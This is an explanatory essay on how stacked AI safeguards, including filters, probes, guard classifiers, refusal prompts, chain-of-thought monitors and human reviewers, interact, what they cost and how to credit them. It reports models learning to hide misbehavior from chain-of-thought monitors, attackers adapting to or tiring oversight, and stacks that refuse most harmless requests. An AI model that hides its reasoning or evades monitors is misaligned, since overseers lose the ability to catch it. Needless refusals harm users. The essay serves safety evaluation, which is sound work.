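Safeguards interact when one changes another's input or behavior. For instance, if one safeguard adds a warning to the user's request, the model writes a different answer, so a classifier that checks answers receives different text. Power plants also interact, as when solar farms make a gas plant start and stop more often. Safeguards can have correlated misses without interacting. In Yang's tests, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus missed many of the same dangerous actions, but neither judge affected what the other read or decided.

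Testing two safeguards separately and counting the misses they share is enough if the safeguards are only correlated. If they interact, either one may give different verdicts when both are running than it did alone, so those counts may be wrong and the developer has to test the assembled stack.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards separately and together on two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat. Most of the results are for Vicuna, which is weaker at refusing harmful requests. They chose the weaker model because nobody can study how safeguards fail together if the safeguards hardly ever fail. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching subjects.

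- A likelihood filter blocks text that the model finds very improbable, such as strings of random characters.
- An anomaly filter also looks for odd strings, but without using a model.
- Two probes read the model's internal activity, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer.
- A guard model, which is a classifier with 8 billion parameters, checks both requests and answers.
- A refusal prompt is an added instruction that makes the model readier to refuse.
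- A voting safeguard makes four copies of the request with some characters changed, gets an answer to each, and sides with the majority on whether to refuse.

In the assembled stack, the two filters and the probes came first, then the guard model, the refusal prompt and the voting safeguard. Any one of them could stop a request. The harmful requests came from an automated attack that adapted to whichever safeguards were in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack three times.

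### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Do the same harmful requests get past both safeguards when the attacker can reword each request to suit each safeguard?
- Do both safeguards miss the same prompt, word for word? The joint-miss formula is about this.
- How much gets through when the attacker faces the assembled stack? This is what a developer most needs to know.

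Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The likelihood filter and the guard model can both fail on the same request without ever failing on the same prompt, because a wording that gets past the filter may look obviously harmful to the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed say an earlier version of their work confused failing on the same request with failing on the same prompt.

Some harmful requests are easier than others to get answered, so the researchers needed a baseline for the tests in which the attacker could reword requests. They ran the attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguards, and the average correlation between two runs' successes was 0.62. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Only five pairs were above 0.62, by at most 0.026, while the three baseline estimates differed by as much as 0.094.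 Without the baseline, the pairs' correlations would have suggested serious shared weaknesses.

The main finding is that no pair of safeguards failed together detectably more than repeated runs of the same attack did with no safeguard present. Adjusting for how easily each request got through unprotected Vicuna removed 71% of the average correlation. The experiment couldn't trace the shared failures to the safeguards rather than to the requests, but this doesn't show that the safeguards were independent.

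To compare safeguards on identical wording, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from one round of attacks and gave every prompt to every safeguard. The guard model blocked 786 prompts, the middle probe 30 and the anomaly filter seven. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none, so their correlation of exactly 1 doesn't establish that they share a blind spot.

The middle probe blocked far more prompts on Llama-2, 514 of 800, but nearly all of them would have failed without it, so its marginal contribution was close to zero. A power plant that generates mostly when the grid has a surplus similarly adds little.

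### Refusals that appeared only in the full stack

The strongest evidence that the safeguards interact comes from the harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the 100 matched requests and 400 from a collection designed to reveal excessive refusals. Every figure below includes the requests that Vicuna refuses without safeguards.

| | 100 matched requests | 400 other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna alone | 8% | 16% |
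| Likelihood filter or anomaly filter | 8% | 16% |
| Early probe | 15% | 17% |
| Voting safeguard | 20% | 31% |
| Middle probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal prompt | 39% | 86% |
| Refused in at least one separate test | 60% | 90% |
| All seven assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

In separate tests, at least one safeguard led to a refusal for 60 of the 100 matched requests. The combined stack refused those 60 and 23 more. Correlation between the safeguards can't explain the extra 23, because if each had behaved as it did alone, the stack would have refused exactly 60 requests, however much their refusals overlapped.

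Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals mainly to the refusal prompt and the voting safeguard, which change how the model answers instead of just blocking. Vicuna may answer a request that comes with either a cautious instruction or a few garbled characters, but refuse one that comes with both. This explanation is plausible, though the results don't isolate those two safeguards from the rest of the stack.

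Overlap between safeguards reduces the number of harmless requests that are refused. If the seven safeguards had refused independently, about 81% of the matched requests would have met at least one refusal, rather than 60%. A developer who picks safeguards that make very different mistakes may catch more harmful requests but will also turn away more legitimate users. In this stack, interaction between the safeguards added more refusals of harmless requests than the overlap had prevented.

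### Harmful requests that got through

Unprotected Vicuna gave harmful answers to 74% of the harmful requests under attack. The next table compares the assembled stacks with a prediction from separate tests, which is the share of requests that got past every safeguard when each stood alone:

| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Best single safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
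| Likelihood filter + anomaly filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe + refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly filter + voting safeguard | 59% | 66% | 65% |

None of the four pairs of safeguards beat the stronger safeguard in it. All six together beat the best single safeguard by about 7 percentage points, less than the 17 predicted from the separate tests.

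Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that interaction between the safeguards explains the missing protection. For the pairs, chance variation in whether the attack succeeds seems a better explanation. The likelihood and anomaly filters only block requests, so neither can change a request that reaches the other, and together they had blocked only seven of the 800 shared prompts. Yet the prediction from the separate tests was still that using both would cut the attack's success rate to 65%. That prediction counts a request as stopped if the attack failed in either test, and attacks sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the filter.

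The baseline shows how large this effect is. Suppose a developer ran the attack twice on unprotected Vicuna and counted only the requests that succeeded both times. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, the joint-miss formula gives about 67%, although no safeguard was present. This 7-point drop is close to the gaps for the four pairs, which range from 7 to 9 points. Chance could have an even larger effect when six separate tests are combined. The comparison is still a good reason to test the assembled stack, because predictions from the separate tests were too favorable in every case where the difference was large enough to measure.

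### How order changes the figures

A safeguard's apparent contribution depends on what the developer has already installed. The Vicuna results make it possible to compare adding the guard model first with adding it last:

| Change | Harmful requests let through | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model added to Vicuna alone | 74% → 3% | 8% → 26% |
| Guard model added to the other six | 57% → 2% | 82% → 83% |
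| Other six added to Vicuna alone | 74% → 57% | 8% → 82% |
| Other six added to the guard model | 3% → 2% | 26% → 83% |

The guard model's false refusal rate looks high when the model is tested alone, but adding it to the other six safeguards raises their combined rate by only one point, because those six already refuse most harmless requests. Adding the six to the guard model raises false refusals by 57 points and reduces misses by an amount too small to distinguish from chance.

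The safeguards ranked differently against a second kind of automated attack, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first and succeeded 22% of the time against unprotected Vicuna. The guard model reduced that only to 19%, while the refusal prompt, which had been useless against the first attack, reduced it to 7%. A developer who kept only the guard model because of its results against the first attack would have dropped the better defense against the second.

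The order in which safeguards run also matters. If each safeguard can block a request on its own and does nothing else, the order affects the computing cost but not what gets through. Suppose a filter costs 1 unit per request and stops 20% of requests, while a classifier costs 100 units. Running the filter first costs an average of 81 units per request (1 + 0.8 × 100), while running the classifier first costs at least 100. If a safeguard rewrites the request or changes the model's instructions, the order can also change what gets through, because every later safeguard receives different material. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested one fixed order and warn that their estimates don't carry over to another.

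### A stronger model and imperfect graders

Such measurements are hard to repeat on a better-protected model like Llama-2, which refuses much more readily than Vicuna. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on only 15% of harmful requests, and the baseline correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50 between pairs of runs, which is too unstable to use for comparison. The seven-safeguard stack let through none of 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless request, while Llama-2 alone refused half of the matched ones. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards let through 6%, compared with a predicted 1%. The best single safeguard let through 5%.

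Deciding whether an answer was harmful was another source of error. An AI grader judged most of the answers, and it changed its verdict in about 5% of cases when it judged the same answer twice. One of the two researchers also labeled 618 answers by hand, mostly difficult ones, and found that the grader had missed 31% of the harmful ones among them. Using the human labels where they existed raised the attack's success rates by up to 6 percentage points but didn't change the main negative finding. Errors of that size can't explain the difference between 74% and 3%, though they could affect the smaller differences between pairs.

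Neither model is close to current ones, and no company would release a chatbot that refuses 83% of harmless requests. The finding that combined safeguards can cause refusals that don't appear when each is tested separately is more likely to hold for current chatbots than the figure of 23.

### Training that weakens a monitor

Training can also interfere with a safeguard that runs later. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a second model can monitor it for signs of planned misbehavior. A developer might want to penalize the first model during training whenever such signs appear.

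OpenAI found that the penalty can make the monitor less effective. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which summarizes that research, models under direct pressure not to have "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up a bad plan or by no longer writing it down. If it only stops writing the plan down, its reasoning looks cleaner and the monitor's miss rate rises, even though nobody has changed the monitor.

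Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90 of them, missing 10. Training with the penalty then halves the misbehavior to 50 tasks, but the monitor now catches only 20 of those, missing 30. Each safeguard looks successful when tested alone, but together they miss three times as many cases as the monitor did before the training.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that chain-of-thought monitoring may be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning of its two gpt-oss models. That choice has a drawback, because unrestricted reasoning can contain made-up content and language that falls outside OpenAI's usual safety policies. OpenAI therefore tells developers to filter, moderate or summarize the reasoning before showing it to users.

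A developer who pays for a stronger monitor may gain nothing from it, depending on how another team trained the model. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained with rewards for something other than the stated task. On coding questions, the monitor recognized the resulting behavior when the models still wrote long reasoning that included a draft of their solution, but not when the reasoning shrank to short, uninformative phrases. A more capable monitor helped only if the reasoning still contained the relevant information.

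Ordinary training may have a similar effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows, though OpenAI calls this control an imperfect measure of monitorability. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

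Training can also make other safeguards more effective. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tested additional training meant to make a model's reasoning more informative. This training substantially restored monitoring in models whose reasoning had become less revealing, including some that had been under direct pressure from a monitor. In models without that problem, it helped both reasoning monitors and probes predict safety-related behavior more accurately on three benchmarks.

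### Safeguards that help one another

Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers combine a probe with a classifier, and each makes the other more useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested such combinations on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the system. The probe and a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and they also outperformed a more expensive combination of two classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, although all three were trained on similar data. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each combination using the same exchanges they tested on, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

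Besides having low correlation, the probe and the classifier offset each other's drawbacks. The probe escalates few exchanges, so the classifier uses less computing, and the classifier prevents many of the refusals that the probe would cause alone. If the system had refused every exchange that the probe escalated in production, it would have refused 110 times as many.

Anthropic's system also combines verdicts differently from the stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, where any safeguard could stop a request. It takes a weighted average of the two scores for each escalated exchange. Suppose both scores ran from 0 to 100 and the system blocked anything above 50. If the probe gave an exchange 35 and the classifier gave it 60, the average would be about 46 (0.55 × 35 + 0.45 × 60), and the user would get an answer. If either safeguard could block on its own, the classifier's score would have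 caused a refusal. Averaging therefore prevents some false refusals, but in this example it would also let a harmful exchange through if the classifier were right.

Human reviewers similarly complement automated safeguards, because an escalation is worth little unless someone can judge it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own AI agents with probes, a model that reviews their behavior, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response.

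Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when reviewers have to read too much. An automated safeguard scored 125 actions by a coding agent and escalated the riskier ones to a reviewer. The reviewer judged the first 25 perfectly, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. If the safeguard escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. The best setting escalated 64% of all actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. With the same safeguard and a reviewer who could handle 50 actions before tiring, the best setting let through 22%.

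Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows how overload could make a stack less safe but doesn't establish how much escalation is right. About two thirds of the simulation's 125 actions were dangerous, far more than a developer would normally expect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when dangerous actions are rare, false alarms can make up most of a reviewer's queue. A more accurate filter can then help reviewers do their job better by reducing false alarms.

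Escalating fewer harmless actions can also make reviewers harder to exploit. Turan simulated an attacker who tires the reviewer with harmless actions before submitting a malicious one. When the safeguard escalated 88% of harmless actions, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When it escalated 26%, the attacker had no success until after about 100 harmless actions.

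## How to cost a safeguard by what it adds

A developer can judge a safeguard as a grid operator judges a power plant with ELCC, by comparing the whole system with and without it. The developer counts the harmful requests that the stack catches only because of the safeguard, then divides the safeguard's cost by that number to get the average cost per extra catch.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 1,000 harmful test requests and is considering three safeguards. A and B are language models that judge each request, and R is a set of rules. Any of them can block a request by itself.

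| | Requests missed alone | Cost | Cost per catch alone | Extra catches once B is installed | Cost per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $4,500 | $5 | 50 | $90 |
| B | 100 | $3,600 | $4 | – | – |
| R | 150 | $5,950 | $7 | 85 | $70 |

Safeguards A and B miss 50 of the same requests, R shares 15 misses with each of them, and all three miss 8. The misses of A and B therefore overlap about as much as those of two of the AI judges that Yang tested, while R's misses are independent of A's and B's.

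Judged alone, B is the best buy, and A looks better than R because it costs less and catches more. Once the developer has installed B, 100 requests still get through. Adding A would catch 50 of them at $90 each, while adding R would catch 85 at $70 each, so R is now the better buy.

Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general rule for what a second safeguard adds:

Extra share caught = p₁ × (1 − q)

Here p₁ is the first safeguard's miss rate, and q is the share of those misses that the second safeguard also misses. For A the result is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5), or 5% of all harmful requests. For R it is 0.1 × (1 − 0.15), or 8.5%.

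The best stack depends on how much a catch is worth to the developer. If a catch is worth between $4 and $70, B alone is best. Between $70 and about $640, B and R together are best. Above that, A is also worth adding, although it costs $4,500 and adds only seven catches. A and B without R are not the best choice at any value per catch, but a developer who can't afford the $9,550 for B and R might still have to settle for them.

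False refusals can change the ranking again. Suppose that, with B already running, R would wrongly refuse another 600 harmless requests and A another 50, and that each wrong refusal does $4 of harm. Each extra catch would then cost $98 with R and $94 with A. Only the additional refusals count, because B would already have refused some of the same harmless requests.

### Two ways to share the credit

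Together, the three safeguards catch 992 requests. Deciding how many of those catches to credit to each safeguard raises the same problem as splitting the cost of one reserve between two identical reactors.

Last-in credit treats each safeguard as the last one added. Without A, the stack would miss 15 requests instead of 8, so A gets credit for 7. B also gets 7. Without R, the stack would miss 50, so R gets 42. These credits add up to only 56, because most of the 992 requests were caught by more than one safeguard, and removing any one safeguard would not let those requests through.

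The Shapley value averages a safeguard's contribution over every order in which a developer could add the safeguards. Three safeguards have six orders. A comes first in two of them and adds 900 catches each time. It adds 50 when it comes second after B, 135 when it comes second after R, and 7 in each of the two orders where it comes last. The average is (900 + 900 + 50 + 135 + 7 + 7) / 6, or about 333.

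| | Last-in credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 333 |
| B | 7 | 333 |
| R | 42 | 326 |
| Total | 56 | 992 |

When safeguards only block requests, a quicker way to get their Shapley values is to split the credit for each caught request equally among the safeguards that caught it, then add up each safeguard's shares.

Last-in credit suits a decision about one safeguard, such as whether to renew a contract for A while keeping B and R. It can't guide a decision about two at once. If a manager dropped both A and B, R alone would miss 150 requests, which is 142 more than the full stack misses, even though the last-in credits for A and B are 7 catches each and add up to only 14.

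The Shapley value works well for dividing a bill or a bonus among several teams or suppliers, because the shares add up to the total. It is a poor guide to what to buy or remove. R gets the least credit, although removing it would do the most damage, because about nine tenths of each safeguard's average comes from the orders in which it is added first, and R catches the fewest requests when used by itself.

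Suppliers could also exploit it. If the supplier of B installed a second, identical copy, its total credit would rise from 333 catches to 482. The second copy would catch no additional requests, so last-in credit would give each copy nothing.

### How safeguards differ from power plants

Two power plants that each produce 900 megawatt-hours a day can usually supply 1,800 between them, but a second safeguard can add only what the first missed. If two safeguards each catch 900 of the same 1,000 requests, the second adds at most 100. If their misses are independent, their miss rates multiply to 1%, so the second adds 90.

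This makes stand-alone costs per catch much more misleading than levelized costs. A catch with R costs ten times as much after B as it does alone, even though R's misses are independent of B's, because B leaves only a tenth of the harmful requests. A catch with A costs 18 times as much, with a factor of 10 from the smaller number of requests and a factor of 1.8 from A's overlap with B. In the model by Ueckerdt and colleagues, integration costs only doubled the cost of wind power at a 40% share.

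If all the safeguards missed requests independently, the tenfold increase would apply to every candidate, and ranking them by stand-alone cost would still give the right order. In the example, the overlap between A and B reverses that order.

An attacker who finds one of the eight test requests that get past the full stack can keep sending it. Grid planners don't have this problem with the weather. A cold spell can disable many gas plants at once, but a grid's weaknesses don't make cold spells more likely or more severe.

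A probe that does well on ordinary prompts can still fail against an attack. On ordinary prompts, one probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one about 93% of the time. An attack designed to get past the probe moved the scores of harmful prompts into the range for harmless ones, and the probe blocked none of them.

Stand-alone figures and measured overlaps are both more misleading for deliberate misuse, because attackers adapt to the safeguards. The figures can understate or overstate how well a stack of safeguards works. A prompt that must get past every safeguard at once is harder to write than a separate prompt for each, so a stack may do better than the safeguards' individual results suggest. But Alotaibi and Ahmed also cite work by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a stack by breaking its stages one after another. Accidents,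 such as an agent deleting the wrong files, are more like the weather, which doesn't adapt, unless the agent is trying to evade its monitor.

Power plants also have a market to correct mistakes. A solar farm that generates when prices are low earns less, so its owner soon finds out. A developer who installs a redundant safeguard sees no such drop in revenue, because caught requests have no market price. The harm that one catch prevents could be anything from nothing to thousands of deaths.

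A developer's own view of what a safeguard costs may differ greatly from the figure it publishes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists strong biological safeguards among measures that were very costly to the company commercially. Computing costs are probably not the main reason, since Anthropic puts the overhead of its newest classifiers at about 1%. Refused requests and lost customers may matter more, but Amodei gave no amount, and he had a reason to stress the sacrifice.

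Grid planners share a reliability target, which AI developers lack. Such a target would determine which safeguards to use in the example. With a limit of 20 misses per 1,000 harmful requests, the cheapest acceptable stack would be B and R, at $9,550. A limit of 10 would require all three safeguards, at $14,050.

No such target exists. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could check, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies can also change the standards they set for themselves. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, complained that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk.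 Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Without a price or a target, stand-alone figures are more misleading, because readers may take "catches 90%" to mean that a safeguard is good enough. A developer also can't use marginal figures to decide when to stop adding safeguards, only to rank them.

As computing gets cheaper, however, relying on a current stand-alone figure does less harm. If the cost of A fell twentyfold to $225, its 50 extra catches after B would cost $4.50 each, and even the last seven, after B and R, would cost $32 each, so the overlap with B would hardly be a reason to leave A out. But the figure has to be current. Anthropic cut the computing for its classifiers more than twentyfold in about a year, while Lazard's average cost for solar power took twelve years to fall by 90%. An old figure for a safeguard will therefore mislead, whether it is a stand-alone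 or a marginal cost.

A poor choice of safeguard is also easier to reverse, since a developer can switch off a classifier in a day, whereas a power plant may run for 30 years. False refusals haven't fallen nearly as fast as computing costs, so they will probably become a larger part of the cost of adding another safeguard.

### When low risk doesn't come from safeguards

A weak stack of safeguards may look successful if there is little for it to stop, just as a grid with unreliable plants can get through a mild winter without blackouts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a low rating to the risk that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could cause a catastrophe.

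Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then considers what would happen if a model were misaligned anyway. Its safeguards include monitoring how its own staff use the models, reviewing code changes, and using sandboxes to restrict what an agent can reach. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it is pervasive and unknown.

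Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, reviewed that part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

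An invented example shows why the reason for a low risk matters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of attempting something catastrophic that it is able to carry out, and the safeguard stack would miss half of such attempts. The yearly risk is 1 in 2,000. If the chance is 1 in 20 for a more capable successor, the risk with the same stack is 1 in 40. A developer who had credited the stack with the original low risk would not expect this fiftyfold increase.

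Limited capability could itself count as a safeguard. Dung and Mai consider a rule that companies build only AI as capable as that of 2010, and reject it because developers would have to give up too much. The capability limit METR relied on requires no such sacrifice, because nobody chose it, but developers are working to remove it. While it lasts, last-in credit for the other safeguards may be close to zero, even if they will be essential for the next model. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change, and these would get no last-in credit until someone needed them.

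The limit may already be weakening. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated AI research.

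Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though nothing was cut. The review is good evidence against crediting the low risk mainly to safeguards, but because it is an expert judgment rather than a measurement, it can't show how much higher the risk would be without a particular safeguard.

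### When a stand-alone figure is enough

For a developer with no safeguards yet, a safeguard's stand-alone cost is also its marginal cost, so B costs $4 per catch if it is the only safeguard.

Stand-alone figures also work for choosing between close substitutes, such as two base load plants. Alone, safeguards A and B miss the same number of requests, and each shares 15 misses with R. Choosing B over A therefore saves $900 without reducing the number of catches, whether or not the developer also installs R. This comparison works only if the candidates overlap equally with the rest of the stack, which a developer can't tell from their stand-alone miss rates.

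A safeguard's stand-alone miss rate can also set an upper limit on the stack's miss rate. If each safeguard can block a request on its own and none changes how the others behave, the stack misses no more than its best member would alone. In the example, the developer could use B's result to promise a miss rate of at most 10% without testing the other two. The promise would hold only for requests like those in the test, and an attacker might send different ones.

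Computing overhead is even simpler. If two safeguards each check every request and have overheads of 1% and 3%, their combined overhead is 4%. But the stand-alone figures can't simply be added when one safeguard determines which requests another checks, as Anthropic's probe does.

### What to report about a stack

A useful report on a stack would include more than a miss rate and an overhead:

- the miss rate and false refusal rate of the assembled stack, with the number of test cases behind each
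- the same two rates with each safeguard removed in turn
- the order of the safeguards, their thresholds and the share of requests each one escalates
- the share of real traffic that each safeguard checks, and any periods when it wasn't working
- who attacked the stack, for how long and with what knowledge of it
- the model versions and test dates
- computing, development and review costs, with the baseline for each
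- any part of the safety claim that depends on limited capabilities, and the test result that would end that dependence

It is easy to overlook how much traffic a classifier reads. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, the company disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it hadn't noticed earlier. As a result, its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk became worse, though still no worse than "low". If a classifier reads only 90% of traffic and misses 5% of the harmful requests it reads, it misses 14.5% of all harmful requests, assuming they are spread evenly, because it can't catch any in the 10% it doesn't read.

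Reports should also state whether a request for human review counts as a catch. This choice and unannounced model version changes both affected Yang's results.

Publishing the eight requests that get past all three safeguards in the example would show attackers how to misuse the system, and publishing exact thresholds might help them too. Developers could publish the totals and show the case-by-case results to outside evaluators in confidence.

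METR's November review is a partial model for this. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. That seems better than a right of veto, because readers can at least learn that something important is missing.

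### The cost of testing whole stacks

Developers could object that this testing is too expensive, because the number of possible stacks roughly doubles with each new safeguard. Three safeguards can form 7 stacks, seven can form 127, and ten can form 1,023. If order also matters, a stack of seven can be arranged in 5,040 ways.

Few decisions require all of those tests. A developer considering one addition needs to test only the present stack and the stack with the addition. Removing each safeguard in turn from a stack of seven takes eight tests, including one of the full stack.

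If the safeguards only block requests, the developer can skip even that and run each safeguard once on the same cases, save every verdict, and calculate the results for any combination. Yang did this with a rule layer and four judges, which can form 31 stacks. In the worked example, three runs of 1,000 requests would likewise be enough to calculate all the catches and credits.

The objection is stronger when safeguards interact, because a developer can no longer predict from saved verdicts what the assembled stack would do. It is stronger still when people have to carry out the attacks. People spent 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, and repeating that effort eight times would take almost 14,000 hours. A developer could reserve human attackers for the full stack and use automated attacks on the versions with one safeguard removed, though Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the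 choice of attack can change which safeguard looks best.

Training techniques are the hardest to test in combination, because each combination may need a newly trained model. Some may be incompatible. Dung and Mai point out that debate and iterated amplification assume a model learns its capabilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas companies usually train for most capabilities first. For such techniques, developers will often have to reason about shared weaknesses instead of measuring them.

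Small contributions are also hard to measure. In the example, removing A from the full stack raises the number of misses from 8 to 15. Because that estimate rests on only seven requests, the 95% range for A's contribution is about 3 to 14 catches per 1,000, so an extra catch could cost from about $300 to $1,600. Narrowing that range would take more harmful requests, not more combinations of safeguards. The developer may not need a narrower range, because if a catch is worth only $100, A is too expensive even at $300 per catch.
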